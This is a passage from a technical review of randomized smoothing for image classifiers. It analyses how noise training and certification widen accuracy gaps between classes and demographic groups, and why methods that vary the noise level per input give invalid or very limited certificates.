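- If it is smoothed without noise training, the single-cluster class gets 36% of the votes at 0 and loses all its members. The split class keeps all of its own.
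- With noise training, the region of the single-cluster class runs from −0.60 to 0.64. That class is now always right, but it also gets 77% of the votes at −0.1. The split class keeps only its distant cluster, so its accuracy is 20%.

In this example, noise training preserves the class that smoothing would have eliminated but nearly eliminates the other. Mohapatra and colleagues scaled a related example to inputs between 0 and 1 and found that the effect began at a σ of about 0.7, within the range that researchers use. They also describe a two-class case in which noise training leaves the best classifier unchanged, but smoothing at a high σ still gives low accuracy.

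Isolated examples have the same problem as small clusters. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* models a noise-trained classifier as a weighted vote among training points. Each point votes for its own label at a location x, with a weight equal to the noise density at its distance from x. In the paper's example, one negative point lies among eight positive ones, and the noise is spread evenly over a disk. When the disk's radius is 1/8, no point's noise reaches another point, so all keep their labels. When the radius is 2, noise from three positive points reaches the negative one, and they outvote it.

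The paper proves that every training set of at least three points has a threshold noise level above which some assignments of labels become impossible to fit. The proof uses an assignment in which a single point has a different label from all others. For Gaussian noise, that point loses its label when

Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) > 1,

where the sum runs over all the other training points xᵢ. A class with few examples, or with examples scattered among those of another class, is therefore the first to suffer in this model. The theorem itself concerns how many labelings a classifier can fit, and the paper does not measure accuracy by class.

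The same formula suggests that these small examples may not carry over to images. If the other 49,999 training images of CIFAR-10 were all at distance 10 from a given image, a typical difference of about 46 out of 255 levels in each color value, the threshold would be σ ≈ 2.15. Closer neighbors would lower the threshold, but noisy copies of clearly different images need not overlap at σ = 0.5 or 1, because only the component of the noise along the line between two images makes them harder to tell apart. Some of the confusion in real networks may therefore come from limits in what they learn from noisy images rather than from overlap that no classifier could resolve.

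An experiment with random labels supports the idea that noise restricts what networks can fit. In the same paper, Gao, Rosenberg and their co-authors replaced the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with random ones and repeated the training 30 times. The network learned every random label in the training set when trained without noise, but its training accuracy fell steadily as σ rose because noise made it harder to give similar images different labels. A real class whose images resemble those of another class poses a milder version of the same problem.

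### Noise training on CIFAR-10

Mohapatra and colleagues expect noise training to enlarge compact classes more than spread-out ones. They reason that, among classes of equal size, a compact class has more of its points near the boundary, so more of its noisy copies land outside and extend its region. At low noise levels, this expansion offsets the shrinking that the vote causes. At high noise levels, it can exceed the shrinking, and compact classes then dominate the rest. The narrow class in the example above behaves this way.

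In their CIFAR-10 results, noise training offsets most, but not all, of the disparity that smoothing alone creates. The ordinary network, without noise in training or voting, scores between 78% and 96% on the ten classes. When it is smoothed at σ = 0.12 without noise training, the class scores range from 0% to 100%. With noise training at the same level, they range from 67% to 94%.

They then tested whether the remaining gap came from a crude estimate of the training loss. Standard noise training draws one noisy copy of an image at each step, which is a rough approximation of an average over all possible noise. Mohapatra and colleagues trained further networks with 10, 25 and 50 copies. The lowest and highest class-wise accuracies, in percent, were:

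| Noise level σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67 to 94 | 76 to 96 | 78 to 96 | 68 to 97 |
| 0.25 | 55 to 90 | 68 to 92 | 65 to 93 | 48 to 84 |
| 0.50 | 46 to 84 | 51 to 84 | 52 to 81 | 0 to 87 |
| 1.00 | 22 to 73 | 28 to 74 | 27 to 72 | 3 to 64 |

Using 10 or 25 copies raised the worst class by 5 to 13 points and narrowed the gap at every noise level. But a gap of about 45 points remained at σ = 1, so sampling error explains only a small part of it. This is consistent with the training objective causing the gap but does not prove it, because some classes may be harder to recognize in noisy images whatever the training method.

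The results for 50 copies are harder to interpret. Using more copies approximates the same loss better, which should not push the worst class from 52% to zero. Mohapatra and colleagues take the collapse as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise training, but an optimization failure seems at least as likely, since the changes from 1 to 25 copies mostly went in the other direction.

These experiments also do not identify the compact classes, so they cannot show that the classes with high accuracy are the ones that expanded. Showing this would require each network's confusion matrix under noise and a measure of how spread out each class is.

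Training may affect the smoothed classifier's behavior more than the vote does. "Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses" compares noise-trained networks with and without the vote on four image datasets. At low noise levels, both versions resisted attacks about equally well. If noise training provides much of the practical robustness by itself, it can also produce gaps between classes before any smoothing.

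### When noise training helps overall accuracy

The two-class example shows that noise training can lower overall accuracy, but in experiments on images it is nearly indispensable. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, tried to determine which data benefit from it. For two classes, they compared the smoothed classifier's error on clean inputs with the original classifier's error. They allowed the noise level in training, α, to differ from the noise level in voting, β.

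Pal and Sulam's answer depends on what they call the interference distance. One class can occupy several separate regions, with the other class filling the space between them, and the interference distance is how far apart those regions are. They use the smallest such distance in one theorem and the largest in another.

They prove that when regions lie far apart, noise training only does harm. Their construction uses ball-shaped regions and noise drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is smaller than the distance between regions. In this setting, training shrinks each region and voting shrinks it again. They also derive an upper bound on the added error for regions of any shape, and this bound rises with both α and β. Some data reach the bound, so noise training can't be guaranteed to help without further assumptions about the data.

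For regions that lie close together, noise training can help by filling the gap between them. Suppose class 1 occupies the numbers from −1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, class 0 occupies everything else, and the test inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1. The vote uses noise spread evenly between −1.9 and 1.9:

1. Without noise training, class 1 covers a total length of 1.8 out of the 3.8 that the noise can reach from zero. That is 47% of the votes, so class 0 wins there and at every other test input. Only 10% of the test inputs belong to class 0, so accuracy is 10%.
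2. Training with noise between −0.3 and 0.3 fills the gap, because most of the noisy inputs that land in it come from class 1. The region of class 1 now runs from −1 to 1 without a break.
3. In the vote at zero, class 1 now covers 2 out of 3.8, or 53%. It wins throughout the test range, and accuracy rises to 90%.

If the gap were wider than 0.3, this training noise could not fill it and the benefit would disappear. Pal and Sulam use an example of the same form to show that the interference distance determines whether noise training helps.

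Their analysis covers only overall error, not the error for each class. In their example, built to show the benefit of noise training, class 1 has 0% accuracy before the training and class 0 has 100%. Afterwards, class 1 has 100% and class 0, the smaller class, has 0%. Overall accuracy rises by 80 points because class 1 is larger, but the gap between the classes stays at 100 points.

Pal and Sulam's theory also rests on a formula that holds only for evenly spread inputs. The formula obtains the noise-trained classifier by averaging the clean class probabilities around each point, which ignores the fact that crowded areas produce more noisy copies than sparse ones. For the narrow and wide classes above, it would shrink the narrow class's region to about ±0.25, whereas the best classifier for noisy inputs expands it to ±1.52. The theorems are therefore of little use for data in which one class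 is much more concentrated than the other.

Pal and Sulam tested their predictions on artificial data first. They placed circles of radius 10 at random in a square with sides of 100 and varied the minimum distance between them. With a minimum distance of 3, noise training never helped. With smaller distances, it helped once the voting noise was strong enough.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise was always better than none. They take this as a sign that real classes have small interference distances, but they did not measure those distances and say it remains unclear how to do so efficiently. A simpler explanation is that a real network trained on clean images has not learned to handle noisy ones, so it would benefit from noise training whatever the distances between regions. Their theory excludes this effect because it assumes that training finds the best possible classifier.

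### Choosing the training noise

The same experiments showed that overall accuracy was often highest when α and β differed. This appears to contradict Cohen and colleagues, who found that certified accuracy fell with any mismatch. But Pal and Sulam measured accuracy without a radius requirement, and the example with the narrow and wide classes shows that the best training noise depends on the radius. The following values are for a voting noise of σ = 1 and exact vote shares, in percent:

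| Training noise | Narrow class, radius 0 | Wide class, radius 0 | Mean, radius 0 | Narrow class, radius 0.5 | Wide class, radius 0.5 | Mean, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 72 | 78 | 0 | 51 | 25 |
| 0.28 | 91 | 67 | 79 | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 97 | 60 | 78 | 58 | 43 | 50 |
| 1.00 | 99.8 | 45 | 72 | 96 | 31 | 63 |

Without a radius requirement, a training noise of about 0.28 is best. It enlarges the narrow class's region just enough to cancel the shrinking caused by the vote, which restores the accuracy of the best clean classifier. At a radius of 0.5, the mean is highest when the training noise is about 1, equal to the voting noise, as in the usual recipe.

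At a radius of 0.5, training with noise of 0.5 gives the weaker class a certified accuracy of 43%, compared with 31% under the usual recipe and zero without noise training, but it lowers the mean by 13 points. The weaker class is the narrow one when there is little or no training noise and the wide one when there is more.

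## Measured gaps between classes and demographic groups (2020 onward)

Smoothed classifiers show large gaps between classes on real images and usually perform worst on cats. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and then smoothed them. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier recognized 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1, it recognized 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Súkeník and colleagues consider this a serious fairness issue that needs a remedy before smoothing is fully ready for practical use.

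Ordinary networks also misclassify cats more often than cars, so smoothing does not cause the whole gap. The amount it adds depends on the noise level and the scale used to compare classes.

### Accuracy by class on CIFAR-10

Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed networks at seven noise levels, up to three times the highest Cohen and colleagues had used. The table gives their average results for the worst and best classes. The row without smoothing comes from a network Cohen and colleagues had published. The odds ratio compares correct answers per wrong answer in the best class with those in the worst.

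| Noise level σ | Worst class (%) | Best class (%) | Gap (points) | Odds ratio | Average radius of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 78 | 96 | 18 | 6.8 | – |
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 25.6 | 6.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 33.8 | 6.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 39.5 | 6.1 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 10 | 1.07 |
| 1.50 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 51.4 | 15 | 1.25 |
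| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 47.8 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 57 | 1.80 |

The gap in percentage points is widest at σ = 1 and then narrows, because accuracy on the best class keeps falling while accuracy on the worst class is already too low to fall much further. At σ = 2, accuracy on the worst class is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

The odds ratio stays between 6 and 7 up to σ = 0.5 and rises steeply after that. If noise divided the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in every class, the ratio would stay constant while the gap in percentage points widened. The results up to σ = 0.5 fit that pattern, so noise in this range may make every class harder to a similar degree, with the worst class starting from a lower level. From σ = 1, the worst class loses much more than this pattern predicts.

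This comparison is approximate because noise need not affect the odds evenly and the row without smoothing comes from a single network. The accuracy of the worst class at σ = 0.5 also had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, enough to move the odds ratio anywhere from 5 to 7.5.

All these gaps are in plain accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues give certified radii only as averages over all classes. The average radius over correctly classified images rises with σ throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80. When misclassified images are counted as having radius zero, the average peaks at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and falls to 0.32 at σ = 3.

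As σ increases, the average certified radius over correctly classified images increasingly reflects the favored classes. At σ = 0.12, the best class supplies 11% of all correctly classified images and the worst class 8%. At σ = 3, the shares are 23% and less than 1%. The σ = 3 shares use an overall accuracy of about 18%, calculated by dividing the average radius over all images by the average over correct ones.

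### The gap in networks without smoothing

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured the errors of each CIFAR-10 class with and without adversarial training. Their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. These are the shares of unaltered test images that the networks misclassified, in percent:

| Training | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
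| Ordinary | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Adversarial | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

The ordinary network already makes six times as many mistakes on cats as on cars, although the paper describes its gap as negligible. Adversarial training increases the gap between the two classes from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the odds ratio rises only from 7 to 8. As with smoothing at low noise levels, robust training makes an existing difference more visible.

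Xu and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 with an L2 radius of 0.5. Cats and dogs again had high errors and cars and ships low ones, whether or not predictions had to hold within that radius. In photographs of house numbers, the digits 3 and 8 were the hardest for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. How the classes rank by error therefore seems to depend more on the images than on the defense.

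ImageNet classes differ far more than CIFAR-10 classes even without smoothing. Mohapatra and colleagues took networks trained without noise, smoothed them and ranked the 1,000 classes by accuracy, with these results in percent:

| Noise level σ | Lowest class | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 14 | 66 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 36 | 52 | 66 | 96 |
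| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 82 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The ordinary network has an 86-point gap between its best and worst classes, so the worst class can lose at most another 14 points to smoothing. The quartiles are more informative. Their odds ratio is 3.8 without smoothing, 3.5 at σ = 0.12, and 12 at σ = 0.25. These networks were not trained with noise, so the collapse at higher noise levels exaggerates what would happen in practice.

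Unequal class sizes cannot explain the CIFAR-10 gaps, because all ten classes are the same size. Wrong test labels cannot explain much either. The ordinary network of Xu and colleagues predicts the labeled class for 89% of cat images, so unless it has learned to reproduce labeling mistakes, wrong labels can account for at most about 11 points of the smoothed classifier's 78% failure rate on cats at σ = 1. Label problems may matter more on ImageNet, where some categories overlap in meaning and a class with 14% accuracy could be one of them.

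Image difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. Telling a cat from a dog may depend on small details that noise hides, while a ship may remain recognizable from its outline and background. Neither Mohapatra and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured how well people, or the best possible classifier, could recognize noisy images of each class, so their results do not separate the effect of information unavoidably lost to noise from the effects of training and voting.

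### Certified accuracy by class

Requiring a certified radius puts the worst class further behind in relative terms. Jin and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 for two families of published models, before applying their own method for reducing the gap. Cohen and colleagues had trained one family on noise alone. For the other, Salman, Li and their co-authors had added adversarial training in 2019, using attacks on the smoothed classifier. Each cell gives the overall certified accuracy followed by the worst-class figure, in percent:

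| Training | Noise level σ | Radius 0.12 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.12 | 71.4 / 38 | 58.6 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 68.0 / 42 | 60.0 / 32 | 42.8 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 59.4 / 36 | 54.6 / 26 | 41.4 / 14 | 23.4 / 2 |
| Noise and attacks | 0.12 | 75.4 / 46 | 69.0 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noise and attacks | 0.25 | 69.4 / 42 | 63.4 / 36 | 50.0 / 22 | 0 / 0 |
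| Noise and attacks | 0.50 | 59.6 / 26 | 54.0 / 24 | 45.4 / 12 | 31.0 / 2 |

For the noise-trained model at σ = 0.5, the worst class's certified accuracy is 61% of the overall certified accuracy at a radius of 0.12, 34% at a radius of 0.5 and 9% at a radius of 1. The gap between them stays between 21 and 29 percentage points because both approach zero. Each class has 50 test images, so one image changes its accuracy by 2 points, and small differences in worst-class accuracy mean little.

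At a fixed radius, more noise can raise the worst class's certified accuracy. At radii of 0.12 and 0.25, the worst class of the noise-trained models does best at σ = 0.25, not at the lowest noise level. A radius of 0.25 requires the true class to get 98% of the votes at σ = 0.12, but only 84% at σ = 0.25 and 69% at σ = 0.5, and difficult classes rarely get nearly unanimous votes. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend limiting the use of high noise levels, which makes sense for plain accuracy, but the best σ for the worst class's certified accuracy depends on the radius.

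Adversarial training improved overall certified accuracy more reliably than worst-class certified accuracy. At σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.25, it raised overall accuracy by 10 points without improving worst-class accuracy. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.12, overall accuracy stayed the same while worst-class accuracy fell from 36% to 26%. Worst-class accuracy did rise in some settings, such as from 38% to 46% at σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.12.

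Certified accuracy is the product of plain accuracy and the share of correctly classified images whose radius is large enough. Combining several studies gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. At σ = 0.5, the models of Cohen and colleagues classify 66% of all images correctly, and Mohapatra and colleagues found 42% for the worst class of similar models. Together with the certified accuracies in the table above, these figures give:

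| Noise training, σ = 0.5 | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 66% | 42% |
| Radius of at least 0.5, among correctly classified images | 63% | 33% |
| Radius of at least 1, among correctly classified images | 35% | 5% |

The worst class therefore has lower accuracy and smaller certified radii on correctly classified images. At a radius of 0.5, overall certified accuracy is about three times that of the worst class. The difference in accuracy contributes a factor of 1.6, and the difference in radii contributes a factor of 1.9. At a radius of 1, most of the disparity comes from the difference in radii. The calculation assumes that the same class is worst in every measurement and that the models are similar enough to compare.

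Jin and colleagues also tested Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. They took a network trained on 50 million images from a diffusion model and found the class on which it originally did worst. They then measured certified accuracy for that class and overall, choosing the best of three noise levels at each radius:

| Radius | Overall (%) | Originally weakest class (%) |
|---|---|---|
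| 0 | 64.8 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 48.6 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 37.2 | 2 |

This selection means the class was already weak before certification, and another class could have lower certified accuracy at a given radius. Even so, its accuracy falls from 40% of the overall accuracy to 5% within a radius of 0.15. On CIFAR-10, a similar disparity appeared only at a much larger radius.

### Measuring robustness bias

A gap can also exist between groups that a network classifies equally well, if one group's images lie closer to the decision boundary. Nanda and colleagues built their measure of robustness bias around this possibility. Let d(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest decision boundary. For a group G and a threshold τ, they define

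RB(G, τ) = | Pr(d(x) > τ, given x in G and classified correctly) − Pr(d(x) > τ, given x not in G and classified correctly) |.

For example, suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of the images in each of two groups. If 70% of the correct images in one group and 30% in the other lie farther than τ from the decision boundary, the robustness bias is 0.4. An attacker who can change an image by τ could cause errors much more often in the second group, even though the two groups have the same standard accuracy.

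The value depends on τ, so Nanda and colleagues also compare groups over all thresholds. They plot the share of a group's images that are classified correctly and lie farther than τ from the boundary, and take the area under the curve. Their summary score is

S(G) = (area for G − area for the other groups) / (area for the other groups).

σ(G) denotes this score and is unrelated to the noise level σ. A score of −0.25 means the area for the group is 25% smaller than for the others.

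Unlike RB, the score S depends on accuracy as well as distance, because the curve counts misclassified images as failures at every threshold. Suppose the network correctly classifies 60% of one group and 80% of another, and every correctly classified image lies at a distance of 1. RB is then zero at every threshold, but S for the first group is −0.25. A negative S therefore does not show that a group's correct predictions are less robust.

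Nanda and colleagues estimated d(x) in two ways, because no one can compute it directly for a neural network at this scale. For an upper bound, they used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change to an image that gives it a different label. When an attack succeeds, the boundary can be no farther away than the altered image. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, the certified radius.

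These bounds, however, apply to different distances. The attacks measure the distance to the ordinary network's boundary, while the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary is different. Nanda and colleagues warn against relying heavily on a comparison between the two methods.

To check the estimates, they trained multinomial logistic regression, a simple linear model for which they could calculate exact distances. They compared the sign of S in 151 groups, defined by class, race or sex, across five classification tasks. The sign matched the exact calculation in 125 groups for each attack and in 101 for smoothing. Random guessing would match in about 75. For a linear boundary between two classes, the smoothing certificate equals the exact distance apart from sampling limits, so smoothing's disagreements probably come from the larger number of classes, the cap on the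 radius or changes in the model during smoothing.

They then examined five widely used image networks. The two attacks agreed with each other in 94% of comparisons. Smoothing agreed with them less often:

| Dataset | Agreement with DeepFool (%) | Agreement with Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adience (faces) | 83 | 80 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 74 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 66 | 67 |
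| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 54 | 54 |

On CIFAR-100, the certificates give almost no information about which classes are easier to attack in the ordinary network. This may be because many classes have scores near zero, where a small error changes the sign, or because smoothing changes which classes are robust. The agreement rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Age, race and sex in face images

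The face datasets Adience and UTKFace label each picture with the person's age group and sex, and UTKFace also labels race. Nanda and colleagues trained networks to predict age group, a task they consider flawed and use only to illustrate robustness bias. In one example, a change with an L2 norm of 0.5 altered the predicted age of a Black woman but not of a white man.

On UTKFace, people aged 40 to 60 and people labeled Black tended to have low scores under smoothing in all the fully trained networks. Children up to 15 and people labeled Asian had high scores. The results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 depended on the network. Adience showed hardly any gap between the sexes.

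Attacks on the ordinary networks, without smoothing, showed a similar racial gap. Five of the six networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and they already showed differences between groups after one pass through the face data. In the attack measurements across all datasets, more than 80% of the groups had scores with the same sign after that first pass as at the end of training. A network trained only on UTKFace had scores close to zero at first, when its predictions were little better than guesses. Nanda and colleagues conclude that pretraining can introduce biases that survive later training.

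Other explanations are possible. The networks classified only 66% to 71% of UTKFace images correctly, and the scores count every error as a failure, so differences in accuracy may explain part of the gap. The age groups are also ordered, so a person aged 40 to 60 can be mistaken for someone younger or older, while a young child has only one neighboring age group. Images of people whose ages are near the cutoff between two groups will naturally lie close to a decision boundary.

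The racial gap may partly reflect age. If one racial group includes more pictures of young children, it will score higher even if race has no effect at any given age. Groups may also differ in number of training images, accuracy of age labels or photograph quality. Nanda and colleagues did not match the groups on these factors. They also give no noise level for their certificates, so it is unknown whether the gaps grow with σ.

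*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial systems on pictures with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption. In the Adience dataset, the two oldest age groups were about 25% more prone to errors than the two youngest. In other datasets, people who appeared masculine were 20% more prone to errors than those who appeared feminine, and people with darker skin were about 25% more prone to errors than those with lighter skin. Dim lighting had a larger effect than any of these demographic differences, raising the chance of an error by 60%.

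A follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), again found that detection was less robust to noise for older people and for people who appeared masculine. Neither study used smoothing or certificates, and both examined natural corruption instead of attacks. But if a base classifier made more errors on noisy pictures of older people, those pictures would tend to receive fewer certificates and smaller certified radii. Because lighting also had an effect, comparisons between demographic groups should account for the conditions in which the pictures were taken.

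### Networks that remove the noise first

Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier could narrow or widen the gaps. A good denoiser may restore details that distinguish difficult classes, but it may also replace missing details with those of a more common or more easily reconstructed object.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the term "hallucination" for denoised images whose content no longer matches the original label, and shows ImageNet examples at σ = 1. If the denoiser turns a noisy image of a cat into a clear image of a dog, even a perfect classifier will predict the wrong class. Gaps between classes could therefore come from the denoiser, and retraining the classifier might not remove them.

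The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the classifier only on denoised images that still resemble their class, because training on hallucinated images makes it generalize worse. This may help on average, but if some classes have more hallucinations, they will contribute fewer fine-tuning examples.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, which trains on the denoiser's worst errors, reports an average certified radius of 2.886 at σ = 1 and higher certified accuracy as σ increases. These overall gains could accompany either a wider or a narrower gap between classes. One could locate any gap by classifying the denoised images from each class with a strong independent classifier and comparing the resulting confusion matrix with that of the complete system. If a class is misclassified in both, the denoiser is probably removing the features that identify it, while failure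 only in the complete system suggests a weakness in that system's classifier.

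## Attempts to vary the noise by input or class (2020 to 2022 and after)

Standard randomized smoothing uses one noise level, σ, for every image. A high σ erases classes with small or narrow regions, while a low σ limits the certified radius for images far from any boundary. From 2020 on, several groups proposed choosing σ separately for each image. Súkeník and colleagues saw this as a possible remedy for the class imbalance that Mohapatra and colleagues had found, but showed that three of the four early methods gave invalid guarantees and that a valid version allowed σ to vary only slightly.

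### Less noise in narrow regions

The earlier example of a class on an interval shows the possible gain from varying the noise. Class 1, which occupies the numbers from −1 to 1, disappears at σ = 1.5 but keeps almost its whole interval at σ = 0.5. But at σ = 0.5 the sampling cap limits an input at 5, deep inside class 2, to a radius of 1.9. At σ = 1.5 the same input would get about 3.9, close to its true distance of 4 from the boundary. A classifier that used σ = 0.5 near the interval and σ = 1.5 far from it would keep class 1 and give distant inputs the larger radius.

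Súkeník and colleagues compared a fixed σ of 0.6 with a varying σ with the same average on their two-dimensional data, in which one class fills a narrow sector of a disk. The varying σ corrected some of the misclassifications near the boundary and gave larger radii to points far from it.

### Choosing σ for each image

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level that gives an image the largest certified radius:

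σ*(x) = the σ that maximizes (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A(x, σ)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B(x, σ))).

Here p_A and p_B are the average scores of the top class and the runner-up when the noise level is σ. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the σ used in training.
2. Draw random noise, scale it by the current σ, and estimate p_A and p_B from the network's scores. Most of their experiments used a single noisy copy at each step.
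3. Change σ slightly in the direction that increases the radius, and repeat.
4. Certify the image at the final σ with 100,000 noisy copies and the usual formula.

For one image the search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368, and for another it raised σ from 0.25 to 0.423. On CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary noise training, certified accuracy rose from 40.1% to 47.8% at a radius of 0.5 and from 29.2% to 38.3% at 0.75. Accuracy without a radius requirement fell from 79.9% to 77.2%.

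The search for σ is meant to protect small regions, but it cannot use the true label, so it may enlarge the certified radius of a wrong answer. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with a class that occupies a disk of radius 1 in the plane. If the search at the disk's center starts with σ above 0.85, the surrounding class wins the vote. Its certified radius grows with σ, so the search keeps raising σ and certifies the wrong answer with an ever larger radius.

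### Why the usual radius is no longer valid

The standard theorem compares the votes for an image and for an altered copy at the same σ, so the alteration only moves the center of the noise. If the classifier uses a different σ for the altered copy, the spread of the noise changes too, and the theorem does not cover the new vote.

Súkeník and colleagues use the same disk as a counterexample. At a point 50 from the disk's center, with σ = 20, the surrounding class gets all but about 0.005% of the votes. The usual formula gives a radius of about 77, so the certified ball includes the disk's center. The certificate is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 20 everywhere, because that classifier would assign even the center to the surrounding class. But if the search at the center starts from 0.25, it ends at a smaller σ and returns the disk's own class, so the supposedly certified ball contains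 a point with a different prediction.

Alfarra and colleagues recognized this problem and, in a later version of their paper, added a memory of earlier predictions. It stores each image the classifier has processed, together with its predicted class and certified ball. A new image is then handled in one of three ways if its ball overlaps a stored one:

- If both predictions agree, the memory stores the new ball unchanged.
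- If the predictions differ and the new image lies inside the stored ball, the image takes the stored prediction, and its ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If the predictions differ and the new image lies outside the stored ball, it keeps its prediction, but its ball shrinks until the two no longer overlap.

This prevents contradictions among the images in one memory. Alfarra and colleagues never found a conflict in their experiments, so the memory did not change any result. The lack of conflicts is weak evidence that the radii were right because, according to Súkeník and colleagues, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 lie so far apart that every image could have a radius of 4 or 5 without a conflict. The memory would accept those radii too, although no calculation supports them.

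The memory also makes predictions depend on the order in which images arrive, which an attacker might manipulate. An image from a narrow class could get the wrong label because a nearby image from another class arrived first. Two devices with separate memories could label the same image differently, and restarting a system would cancel its earlier guarantees. Súkeník and colleagues raise similar objections to a 2021 method by Wang and co-authors, which divides the space of images into regions with different noise levels as test images arrive.

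### A certificate for changing noise

Súkeník and colleagues derived a certificate that remains valid when σ changes. Suppose the top class gets a share p of the votes for image x₀ at noise level σ₀, and the classifier uses σ₁ for an altered copy x₁. The certificate then takes four steps:

1. Among all base classifiers consistent with p, find the one that gives the top class the fewest votes at x₁. If σ₁ equals σ₀, its boundary is flat, as in the standard proof. If σ₁ is smaller, the competing class occupies a ball. If σ₁ is larger, the competing class occupies everything outside a ball.
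2. Calculate the competing class's share of the votes at x₁. This requires the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared distance of a noisy point from a center other than its own.
3. Certify x₁ if that share is below one half.
4. Extend the result to all altered copies by limiting how fast σ can change.

The limit in the last step is

|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ r · ‖x₀ − x₁‖,

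where r is the greatest permitted rate of relative change. At distance R, σ₁ must then lie between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). Súkeník and colleagues prove that only these two extremes need checking. The certified radius is the largest R at which the top class keeps its majority in both cases.

For the same σ₀ and p, this radius can never exceed the one for fixed noise. Varying σ therefore helps only if it gives an image a better σ₀, and that gain must outweigh the loss from the stricter certificate. In many dimensions, and for small changes in σ, the corrected radius is roughly

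R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1 + 2dr²σ₀²).

With r = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, this reduces the radius by about 0.4% at σ₀ = 0.12, 2% at 0.25 and 7% at 0.5. For ImageNet images with 196,608 color values, the radius would shrink by about 70% at σ₀ = 0.5. Súkeník and colleagues could not test ImageNet because the calculation becomes numerically unstable in so many dimensions.

### Why σ can vary so little

A small change in σ is easy to detect when an image has many values. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so the squared length of the noise divided by σ² has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or about 78, which is only 2.6% of the mean. Reducing σ by 2.5% lowers the squared length by about 5%, or two standard deviations. One can therefore usually tell from the length of the noise which of the two values of σ was used, although a person would see no difference between the images.

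A base classifier could respond to that difference, for example by answering "cat" when the squared length of the noise is above a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean, and "dog" otherwise. About 97.7% of the noisy copies are then classified as "cat", and at σ = 0.5 the usual formula gives a certified radius of 1.0. If σ falls by 2.5% and the image stays the same, the mean falls to the cut-off and only about half of the copies are still classified as "cat".

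Real networks probably do not behave like this, but the vote share alone cannot rule it out. Súkeník and colleagues therefore prove that certification is impossible if σ₁ is too far below σ₀. The first three rows of the table convert their limits into the largest possible reduction from σ₀ to σ₁, and the last row gives the result of an exact calculation for CIFAR-10:

| Images | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99993 |
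|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.4% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, exact | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.8% |

If σ falls by more than this, the certificate covers no altered copy, however close to the original. A similar limit applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. For a copy at a nonzero distance from the original, the two noise levels must be closer still, because the alteration uses up part of the margin.

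For example, an image with p = 0.999 at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of about 1.5 with fixed noise. To certify even a radius of 1 with varying noise, the classifier must keep σ at or above about 0.48 everywhere within that distance of the image. The earlier experiments used noise levels from 0.12 to 1, a far wider range than this allows.

Larger images do not solve the problem. They lie farther apart, so σ has more room to change between them, but they also need more noise for comparable protection. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that r must fall in proportion to 1/d, while distances between images grow only with √d. The relative difference in σ between two typical images must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

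### Effects on accuracy and class balance

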